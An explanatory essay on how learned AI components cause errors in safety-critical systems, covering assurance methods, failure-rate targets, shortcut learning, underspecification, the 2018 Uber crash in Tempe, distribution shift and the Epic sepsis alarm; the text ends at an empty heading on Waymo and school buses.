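# The errors AI introduces into critical systems, the risk they add, and why trust is harder to establish

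## Critical systems and how their software earns trust

A critical system is one whose failure can cause physical harm or the loss of a service that many people depend on. An airliner's flight control computer, for example, turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, and a wrong command close to the ground leaves no time to recover. Many hospitals use software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scores patients' records and alerts a nurse when a score passes a threshold. Much of the harm occurs when a patient with sepsis gets a low score and nobody goes to check on them. In a grid control room, staff and software balance electricity supply and demand across a region, and a failure can leave a city without power.

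The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which covers only physical harm to people, property or the environment. A bank's payment system falls outside that definition because it injures nobody when it stops. The wider definition includes it because people depend on it to receive wages and pay for food.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recounts how control of critical systems passed from mechanical governors to analog autopilots and then to digital computers. The software in those computers consists of rules that programmers wrote, and over several decades engineers and regulators worked out how to justify trust in it. An AI component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. Whether the same methods can justify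 trust in it depends on what they require.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable systems give the terms "failure", "fault" and "error" fixed meanings. A failure occurs when the whole system departs from what people specified or expected it to do. A fault is the cause, such as a broken part, a coding mistake, a design oversight or, where a component learned from data, a gap in that data. An error comes between the fault and the failure. It is a wrong output or action of a component, and it puts a wrong value inside the system, which may or may not make the system fail.

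The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 show the chain in a system without AI. The aircraft had a flight control function called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air. A sensor fault produced the error, a false angle. The flight control computer held this value in the same form as a true one, and MCAS responded to it. The failure occurred when MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. The chain could have stopped earlier if the software had compared the reading with one from a second sensor. The comparison would have shown a disagreement, the software could have switched MCAS off, and the crew would have landed an aircraft with only a bad sensor.

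Bloomfield and Rushby group the ways of breaking the chain by where they act. Fault avoidance keeps mistakes out during development. Fault tolerance catches errors in the running system, as comparing the two sensors would have done. Where neither works, designers can still make the system fail safely, so that a defective train stops and staff take it out of service. They judge that developers cannot currently achieve fault avoidance for AI components, because nobody understands well enough how a trained model works internally. Developers must then rely mostly on catching errors, for instance with a guard, a simpler part that checks an AI component's output and blocks it when it is unsafe.

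A system can fail even when every component meets its own requirements, because components can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent disasters to such interactions, alone or combined with component errors. They still concentrate on component errors because they consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of them.

A hazard is a circumstance that carries an unacceptable risk of harm, such as an airliner pitching nose-down without a pilot's command. Risk is how often a harm occurs multiplied by how severe it is. An accident that kills a hundred people once a century and a defect that kills one person a year therefore carry equal risk, although the public seldom treats them as equal. The National Academies add tolerable risk, the level that a society accepts in a given setting, and define a system as safe when its risk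 is below that level. The same aircraft may therefore be safe enough for an air force but not for an airline. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out the level between them, because no measurement can settle it. A level that is too strict can also prevent useful work, such as the Wright brothers' flights, which carried a risk that no airline passenger would accept now.

### From hazard analysis to certification

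Assurance is the process of justifying a claim that harmful failures will stay below a stated rate. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how this works for conventional critical systems, with examples from an autopilot.

Engineers first describe the system's environment, which for an autopilot includes the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with the ways they fail and how often. They then carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances that could lead to harm. In one established method, HAZOP, analysts take each output of the system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, analysts may have to add "is a lie" and "is biased" to the list. Engineers change the design to remove or reduce each hazard, but the change can introduce new ones. For example, a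 fire suppression system in an electronics bay reduces the danger of fire, but engineers must then consider what happens when that system fails. They repeat the analysis until the results stop changing.

Engineers use this to write requirements, which state what the system must do in the world, such as hold the aircraft's altitude within a certain range, but leave open how. Safety requirements add limits, such as acceptable failure rates and the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure of a civil aircraft. Before anyone relies on the requirements, engineers have to validate them by showing that a system that met them all would have its hazards under control. Bloomfield and Rushby believe the 737 MAX went wrong at this step because its developers never dealt with the likelihood and consequences of one faulty angle sensor.

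The team next writes a specification, which states what each component must do so that others can check its behaviour. Programmers write code to meet the specification, and the team keeps a record linking each requirement to the relevant parts of the specification and the code. Reviewers can use this record to check whether the specification covers every requirement and whether the code meets the specification. They can also start from the code and look for anything that no requirement calls for. For example, a programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole library of them, and the team then has to show that the unused functions can do no harm.

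The methods for checking critical software are fairly simple. Colleagues read the code, software tools scan it without running it, and testers run it. More critical systems need checkers who are more independent of the developers. Mathematical proof plays a small part. Testing supplies only some of the evidence, because no feasible amount of testing could by itself show that failures are as rare as aviation standards require.

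Finally, the developers assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. A regulator uses such evidence to decide whether to allow the system into service. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because whether software is hazardous depends on where it is used. The same altitude routine may be harmless in one aircraft and dangerous in another. Most critical industries have their own standard for the process. The National Academies list DO-178C for aviation, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62425 for railways, as well as IEC 61508, a general standard used in many fields.

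Oversight continues after certification. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the regulator can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX from 2019 to 2020.

In 2022 commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to taking one flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Pilots, maintenance and air traffic control contribute much to that record, as does software. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from code that failed to meet its requirements, and that all software-related accidents trace back to the requirements or the analysis behind them. If they are right, conventional assurance is strongest where people read a design, understand it and compare it with a specification.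 They expect this to be difficult for AI because engineers lack strong knowledge of how a trained model operates in any particular instance.

### How rare failure has to be

The strictest requirement in common use covers what aviation rules call catastrophic failure conditions, which would prevent continued safe flight and landing. No such condition should be expected to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a maximum failure rate from this requirement. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. The upper figure gives somewhat more than a billion flight hours, so the rate must be no worse than about one failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

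Requirements are less strict for systems whose failure would do less harm. Many standards grade systems by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and each higher level requires more redundancy, more testing and tighter limits on design. In an example from the National Academies, traffic lights at a junction might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4.

Road vehicles show how hard it can be to set a target failure rate. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A target ten times better, one death per billion miles, is about one in 33 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to one in ten million. They doubt that the public would accept it. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, though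 the country's traffic now kills roughly 3,200. A target a hundred or a thousand times better than human drivers would match or exceed the standard for airliners. The argument for such a target is based on what the public would tolerate, not on any regulator's rule. A regulator who cared only about the number of lives saved could reasonably accept a much less strict target.

The National Academies compare aviation's required error rate of one in a billion with the performance of a 2019 image recognition model, which correctly classified 97.0 per cent of pictures on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The comparison is rough because the model's error rate is per photograph and the aviation rate is per hour, and a misread photograph does not always lead to a failure. But the gap is about seven orders of magnitude, which is large even allowing for these differences, and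 the committee concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close it alone. The design of the surrounding system has to make up the difference, for example by including radar that detects objects the camera software misses.

### Learned components, language models and agents

A learned component is typically a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. In the most common form of training, developers supply examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian", and a training program adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs mostly match the answers. Nobody writes down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies observe that the examples take the place of a written specification. Some rate of error is inherent in the method because the component generalises from a sample. Other components learn by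 trial and error, from rewards for good outcomes. This produces a policy, which maps the observed state of the world to a control action.

A large language model is a learned component trained on text to predict the next word from the words before it. Because the text itself provides the right answers, developers can use enormous amounts of it to train models with billions of adjustable numbers. The resulting model can summarise a patient's record, answer an operator's question or write program code. Its makers do not build it for a particular system, so they lack the known environment that all the early steps require in Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the conventional route to assurance. Whoever builds the model into a hospital or a control room therefore has to describe the surroundings, the hazards and the requirements, and that is usually someone who had no part in training it.

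An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. Typically, a language model produces a command, such as a database query or a change to a setting. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A mistake in a summary has no effect until someone reads it, whereas an agent's mistake may alter a record immediately, and its later actions then start from the altered record.

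### How far adoption has gone

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write that "critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations" and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The consequences of failure vary by sector. When a model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility can cut off power or water. AI also depends on infrastructure, since it needs data centres, electricity and water. They want remedies now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

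How much of this reliance already exists depends on what one counts. Health care has the best official figures. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government data brief, reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. The survey covered non-federal acute care hospitals, of which 51 per cent responded, and the results are weighted to correct for non-response. "Predictive AI" here includes older statistical methods as well as machine learning, and a model that predicts missed appointments counts as much as one that predicts deterioration. Still, about nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks or likely course, as the sepsis alarm does, and about 45 per cent used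 it to recommend treatments. Use for billing grew fastest, from 36 to 61 per cent.

In the same survey, 71 per cent of hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and a further 11 per cent had evaluated some, while 15 per cent of respondents did not know. Fifty-eight per cent had checked all or most of their models after putting them into use. Such evaluations are useful, but an airliner's manufacturer would have to evaluate every flight control function. Recorded use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, was lower. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts it at 31.5 per cent of 2,174 hospitals in 2024, with another 24.7 per cent planning to adopt it within a year.

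In finance the main official source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86 per cent of 196 firms used AI and that most had at least one system in production. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share at 75 per cent, up from 58 per cent in 2022. The rise is less certain than these figures suggest because the respondents and the scope of the questions both changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The detailed findings also rest on only the 105 firms that answered in full.

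Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents. Most of the agents recommend actions to people, who decide whether to carry them out, and only 2 per cent of respondents gave agents broad autonomy. Even with planned deployments included, fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Hong Kong's securities regulator ran a smaller survey, of 20 large financial institutions, in July and August 2026 that separated pilots from operational use. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 per cent had agents in business operations and a further 25 per cent had pilots. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) describes a need to move "beyond isolated pilots", which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 86 per cent.

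Transport seems to lack a comparable count. The National Academies say machine learning is already indispensable in the automotive industry, and list self-driving vehicles, avionics and traffic control among its safety-critical applications. They give no figures for vehicles or control centres.

For energy, the most recent figures come from the consultancy Deloitte, which surveyed executives of 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience* reports that every utility was piloting or deploying traditional AI and 38 per cent were piloting or deploying agents. These percentages combine trials with working systems, so a utility with one experiment counts the same as one that relies on AI every day. The most mature uses were equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and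 outage management. If a model overlooks a cracked insulator in a photograph, there is usually time for another inspection, but a wrong switching command on the grid takes effect at once. The survey does not separately count the utilities that let AI issue such commands, the figure most relevant to the warning from Pendleton and colleagues.

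## Errors with no faulty line of code

A learned component can do harm even when every line of its code works as written. The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies the inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats this many times. Programmers can check this code and the training program that set the numbers, and find nothing wrong with either. The network's ability to tell a pedestrian from a bicycle depends on the learned numbers, which no programmer chose, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do with a new picture.

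### A specification made of examples

Since the training examples take the place of a written specification, designers have to specify the examples. According to the National Academies, they train the component on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy against the amount, and pick an accuracy target from the curve. A higher target requires more data, and a lower one leaves more errors for the rest of the system to handle. Either way, the designers accept a rate of error before the component exists. If the target is 98 per cent, a component that reads 98 out of 100 pictures correctly has met it, even though the other two readings may each put a cyclist in the wrong place.

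Training examples can never cover every case. A self-driving car combines camera images with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and nobody can collect every possible combination of the two. Developers therefore assume a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. If the network recognises a stop sign at 20 and 40 metres, it should recognise one at 30. The assumption holds often enough to make learned components useful, but the National Academies warn that some algorithms have inherent difficulty satisfying it.

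In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) consider how to specify pedestrian recognition. Rules capture such everyday categories only in part, and people need examples as well, which is why developers turned to machine learning for the task. But Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A written rule such as "stop for any person in the lane" applies to an unlimited number of situations, including ones its author never imagined. A training set covers only the situations in it, which may not be typical of the rest. Training also can't count as a check, because the training program fits the model to the examples, so the model's agreement with them is not independent evidence.

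The training examples can also be wrong. For object recognition, a person draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. If that person misses a cyclist, the missing box amounts to a mistake in the specification, among perhaps millions of correct boxes.

### Harm without a malfunction

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, which was still a draft when Salay and Czarnecki wrote, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. It covers foreseeable misuse and the limits of sensors and algorithms, including learned algorithms. Engineers call such limits functional insufficiencies. For example, a camera may work perfectly while its software cannot pick out a dark coat against a dark road. A self-test that detects when the camera stops sending images will not detect this insufficiency. According to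 Salay and Czarnecki, the draft called for considering such limits during hazard analysis and vehicle testing but, unlike ISO 26262, set no requirements for how to develop the software itself.

A harmful output can be accurate. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers expected them. An accurate output is close to the truth or, for a component that learned from rewards, close to the best-scoring action. An expected output matches the performance developers saw when validating the component. The four combinations are called hazard contribution modes.

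A lane-keeping component can produce an output that is expected and accurate but still dangerous. If road crews have moved a lane and left the old line visible, the component can measure the distance to that line correctly and the car will still steer into the neighbouring lane. On an ordinary road, the same component can produce an output that is expected but inaccurate. Small sensor errors add up, the component places the lane boundary farther away than it is, and a routine correction takes the car across it.

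Smith and colleagues illustrate the unexpected and accurate mode with an imagined drone that learned from rewards to avoid collisions. Banking left is legitimate and scores well in many situations. But when another aircraft appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right, and a drone that banks left turns into the other's path. Their example of an unexpected output with error is a pedestrian detector that has good average scores but misses someone in dark clothing against a dark background, so the brakes never engage.

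Smith and colleagues define error as how far an output is from the truth, whereas dependability engineers compare the output with what the system was required to produce. An output can therefore be somewhat inaccurate and meet its requirement, but still be unsafe because the requirement allows more inaccuracy than the safety limit does.

The examples are hypothetical, and Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to analysis without claiming that they are complete. Whether a mode is expected also depends on how much a particular team foresaw, but the distinction still affects how developers can respond. They may be able to prevent expected modes with better training data or by penalising dangerous outputs during training. For unexpected modes, they have to rely more on catching the output while the system runs.

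### Shortcuts, proxies and underspecification

Three mechanisms account for many of these errors, and the simplest is the shortcut. The National Academies describe a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Snow and bears appeared together in its training pictures, so detecting snow gave the right answers. The system would presumably fail with a bear on grass or a husky in winter. Nobody had specified that it should classify by the animal itself, and its score didn't show that it was using the background instead.

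In a similar case from medicine, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink (cited in D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink indicated their judgement, which may have drawn on information that was not in the picture. A network has to use the ink to get the best possible score on such pictures. But when a clinic uses the network to help make a diagnosis, doctors will not have marked the lesion yet.

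A proxy target is a quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the one they need. Researchers tried several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying. One method produced readable rules, including one that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern in the records was real. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher, explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek care sooner. The treatment brought their death rate below that of the general population.

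The plan was to treat low-risk patients as outpatients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the case, points out that asthmatics have less risk only if they get quick and aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home might have withheld the care that kept asthmatics' risk low. The doctors needed to know the risk a patient would run without special treatment, but the records contained the risk after treatment. Caruana (2022) considers such a model good enough for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. He lists the same misleading pattern for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease.

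More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because they would have confirmed the pattern, and the same is true of the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call these structural failures because the training data conflict with the intended use, so a model that fits the data well must be wrong in use.

Their own subject is underspecification, which need not involve such a conflict. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours 3 and 7 over 6 and 4. Training a large model presents a similar problem. Let R(f) be the average loss of a model f on data like the training data, where loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. Many different settings of the learned numbers give almost the same low R(f). Training returns one of these models, and the usual test on held-out examples cannot show whether it is a good choice, because that test estimates only R(f). If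 every bear in the data stands in snow, a model that recognises bears by their shape will get the same score as one that relies on the snow.

The model developers get can depend on trivial choices. D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and prediction from health records. They varied details such as the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices like the network's starting values. The models did equally well on the ordinary test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use specially designed inputs, for instance to compare groups of patients or alter one feature of a picture. The models' results diverged in every application the team examined. This is evidence against the structural explanation as a complete account, since a conflict between data and use should give identically trained models the same defect.

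The stress tests show that such differences exist, but they don't measure how often the differences would cause harm in service. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can steer training towards a better-behaved model without losing accuracy on the ordinary test, but only if they know which behaviour they want and test for it explicitly.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the event from the vehicle's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

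The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path using its tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already found it, and a goal typical of its class. For example, the typical goal of a vehicle in a lane was to continue along that lane. When the classification changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new.

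| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
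| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking from left to right across the car's path throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of that movement. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software combined that history with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later it no longer could.

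The software had a pedestrian category that applied anywhere, although accounts of the crash sometimes suggest that it had none for people outside a crossing. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, but it could still have predicted such a crossing from the victim's speed and direction if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one. The NTSB report is not entirely consistent about why. One passage connects the misclassification with the absence of a crosswalk, while the later analysis attributes it to the general difficulty of identifying objects and treats the missing goal as a separate limitation.

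The unstable classification was presumably the learned error, since the NTSB mentions that such systems rely on machine learning, and classifying objects from sensor data is a typical use of it. Human decisions did much to turn that error into a death. Engineers had chosen to discard an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. That rule does little harm when classifications are stable, but here it removed evidence that could have compensated for the instability. The missing goal was also a decision, or an omission. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it.

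Other decisions limited the car's braking in the last second before it hit her at 39 miles an hour. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If full permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

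Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the Volvo system's radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test with a dummy gave broadly similar results. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

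The NTSB expected a system under development to misclassify objects, and judged that the danger depended on the other layers of protection. In dependability engineering terms, the classifier produced the error, and people had removed or weakened most of the safeguards that could have kept it from becoming a failure.

### Wrong requirements in conventional software

Conventional software can also do harm without a faulty line of code if its requirements are wrong, as they were on the 737 MAX. If a wrong requirement is the same kind of error as one an AI component learns, there is less reason to treat AI components differently.

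Some of the errors in this section can also occur without machine learning. Uber's missing goal was a gap in the requirements, and a programmer who wrote the path prediction by hand could have left the same gap. The pneumonia model predicted what it was built to predict, and a statistician working by hand would have reached the same wrong answer about asthma. Functional insufficiency also covers limits outside machine learning, such as the range of a radar. Smith and colleagues accept that their modes apply to any software whose effects are difficult to specify in advance, but note that conventional software already has its own methods of hazard analysis.

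Shortcuts and underspecification can cause errors even when the written requirement is correct. The requirement to distinguish bears from dogs was sound, and no one wrote "look for snow", so reviewers had no sentence to object to. Developers convey the intention to a learned component through examples, which also fit many other rules, such as looking for snow.

Even a wrong requirement can be harder to fix when a component learns from data. The corrected requirement for the pneumonia model is to predict the risk patients would face without special treatment. A programmer could turn a corrected rule into code, but a learned component needs records of asthmatics with pneumonia who received no such treatment, and Caruana considers collecting those records unethical.

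### Finding and repairing the fault

In conventional software, engineers can use the record linking requirements to code to find the requirement that was wrong, or the code that departs from it. They fix it and check whatever depends on it, and the rest of the program stays as it was. Uber's engineers could repair two of the defects from the Tempe crash in roughly this way. They added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and they made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed. Each change can be described in a sentence, and a colleague can judge whether it makes sense.

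A neural network can misclassify an input without any line of its code being faulty. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the checking methods in ISO 26262 remain usable when software lacks a full specification or a readable implementation, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. With readable code but no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, which include reading through the code. A typical neural network has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and about 52 per cent of the testing methods still apply. These figures do not measure how many faults each method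 would find.

Engineers can look for shortcuts. The National Academies recommend tools that show which parts of a picture influenced the answer, and tests that change the background but leave the object alone. If the model labels a bear as a dog when grass replaces the snow, the engineers have found a shortcut. They can then retrain the model with added pictures that break the link between snow and bears. Such tests work best for a shortcut that somebody already suspects. The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one of their methods produced rules that people could read. Their neural networks were more accurate and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there. Caruana asks what other bad patterns might remain in such a network after its developers removed the one about asthma. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients and chose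 a simpler statistical model.

Some learned models allow a more direct repair. Caruana uses a type of model that represents the effect of each factor, such as age, as a separate curve. In a model of pneumonia risk, the age curve had a problem above 100, and he corrected it by forcing the curve to move in one direction only. Anyone can inspect the curve before and after the correction. Salay and Czarnecki observe that more expressive models are typically harder to interpret, and developers generally want expressive models for recognising objects in traffic.

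Engineers usually correct an error in a neural network by changing the data and training again. Retraining can alter any of the learned numbers, including those behind answers that were already right. Because of underspecification, the new model may also match the old one on the ordinary test but behave differently in conditions the test leaves out. Engineers therefore must retest every behaviour that matters, as well as the one they set out to correct.

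Uber's repair shows how limited the evidence for a fix can be. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. Uber ran the test itself, and the new version also included changes that were not made in response to the crash. The test covered one pedestrian on one road, so it does not measure how often the new classifier would miss others.

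## Errors in conditions the training data did not cover

Uber tested its repaired software on the sensor data from one crash, but its cars would later drive on other roads, in other weather and around other people. A learned component's error rate generally rises as its inputs become less like its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between a component's training data and the data it receives in use. "Distribution" refers to how often each kind of case occurs, so it can shift without any new kind of case appearing, as when a hospital starts to admit the same kinds of patients in different proportions.

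Let x stand for an input, such as a patient's record, and y for the correct answer, such as whether the patient has sepsis. The training data come from a distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination. Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the conditions in which a system is used can differ from its training data in either factor. P(x) changes when a self-driving car trained in Arizona is used in a snowy city, where stop signs look different but mean the same thing. P(y | x) changes when a new treatment lowers the risk of sepsis for patients whose records look the same as before. Engineers can detect a change in P(x) from the inputs alone, but to detect a change in P(y | x) they need the correct answers, which in a hospital may take days or months to arrive.

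### Where the shift comes from

The National Academies trace distribution shift to three causes, one of which is that the developers hardly sampled some conditions in the operating domain when they collected training data. A network trained on clear pictures of stop signs has difficulty with signs in harsher weather or worse light. Robots that learned to grasp objects succeed far less often when the scene or the shape of the gripper changes. In one drone race, a controller that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. The National Academies report that human champions easily outflew it once the track changed a little.

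Training in simulation can also cause these errors. Developers often have no alternative, because nobody can collect thousands of real recordings of children running in front of cars. But a simulator simplifies the world, and a component can learn the simplifications. If simulated pedestrians never hesitate at the kerb, a component trained to predict their movement sees no examples of hesitation to learn from.

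Shift also occurs when rare cases become common. Training usually minimises the average error, so it tends to improve performance on common cases even when that worsens performance on rare ones. Suppose a component gets 1 per cent of common cases and 30 per cent of rare cases wrong, and rare cases make up 2 per cent of its work. Its overall error rate is about 1.6 per cent. If it is moved to a place where those cases make up 40 per cent of the work, the overall rate rises to 12.6 per cent, even though its error rate on each kind of case is unchanged. The National Academies say developers often meet this problem when a medical imaging system is trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

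A component can also suit its surroundings at first and gradually become less suited to them as they change, which engineers call drift. Manufacturers bring out new vehicles, doctors change how they test and treat, and new diseases appear. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, because a system in them will encounter new things even inside its operating domain. They want developers to continually detect novelties, collect data on them, retrain the component and adjust whatever acts on its outputs. Drift is easier to overlook than a move to a new hospital, because no single event prompts anyone to evaluate the model again.

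### How an alarm's reliability depends on the patients

A change in conditions can make an alarm much less useful without changing how well it distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients for whom the alarm sounds, and specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it stays silent. For example, an alarm with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity might be used on 10,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

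| | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 15% |

The general formula, for a proportion p of ill patients, is:

share of correct alerts = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When illness is rarer, there are fewer correct alerts, but the number of false alerts stays roughly constant because nearly everyone is healthy in both hospitals. In the first hospital, two in three alerts lead a nurse to a sick patient. In the second, about six in seven alerts are false, and a nurse might reasonably begin to respond more slowly. To raise the share of correct alerts back to 67 per cent, the second hospital would need an alarm with a specificity of about 99.5 per cent, which would produce about one-eleventh as many false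 alerts.

Even if the developers measured sensitivity and specificity correctly, a hospital could not work out from the published figures alone how often an alarm would be correct, because that also depends on how common the condition is among its own patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which comes with a sepsis alarm. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the alarm at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They compared the alarm's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays.

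At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases. It produced alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also measured the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model's result was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

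Distribution shift probably explains some of that gap, since Epic had developed the model on records from three other health systems between 2013 and 2015. But the study did not isolate the effect of the shift, and part of the gap comes from which scores are counted. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis, the area under the curve rose to 0.80. By then doctors may already have noticed the illness, so a high score counts as accurate but gives them little help.

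These figures describe an old version of the model. The medical news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled it and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch between hospitals. But it can't prevent drift afterwards, and it leaves each hospital with a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital becomes weaker evidence that the alarm works at another.

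### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

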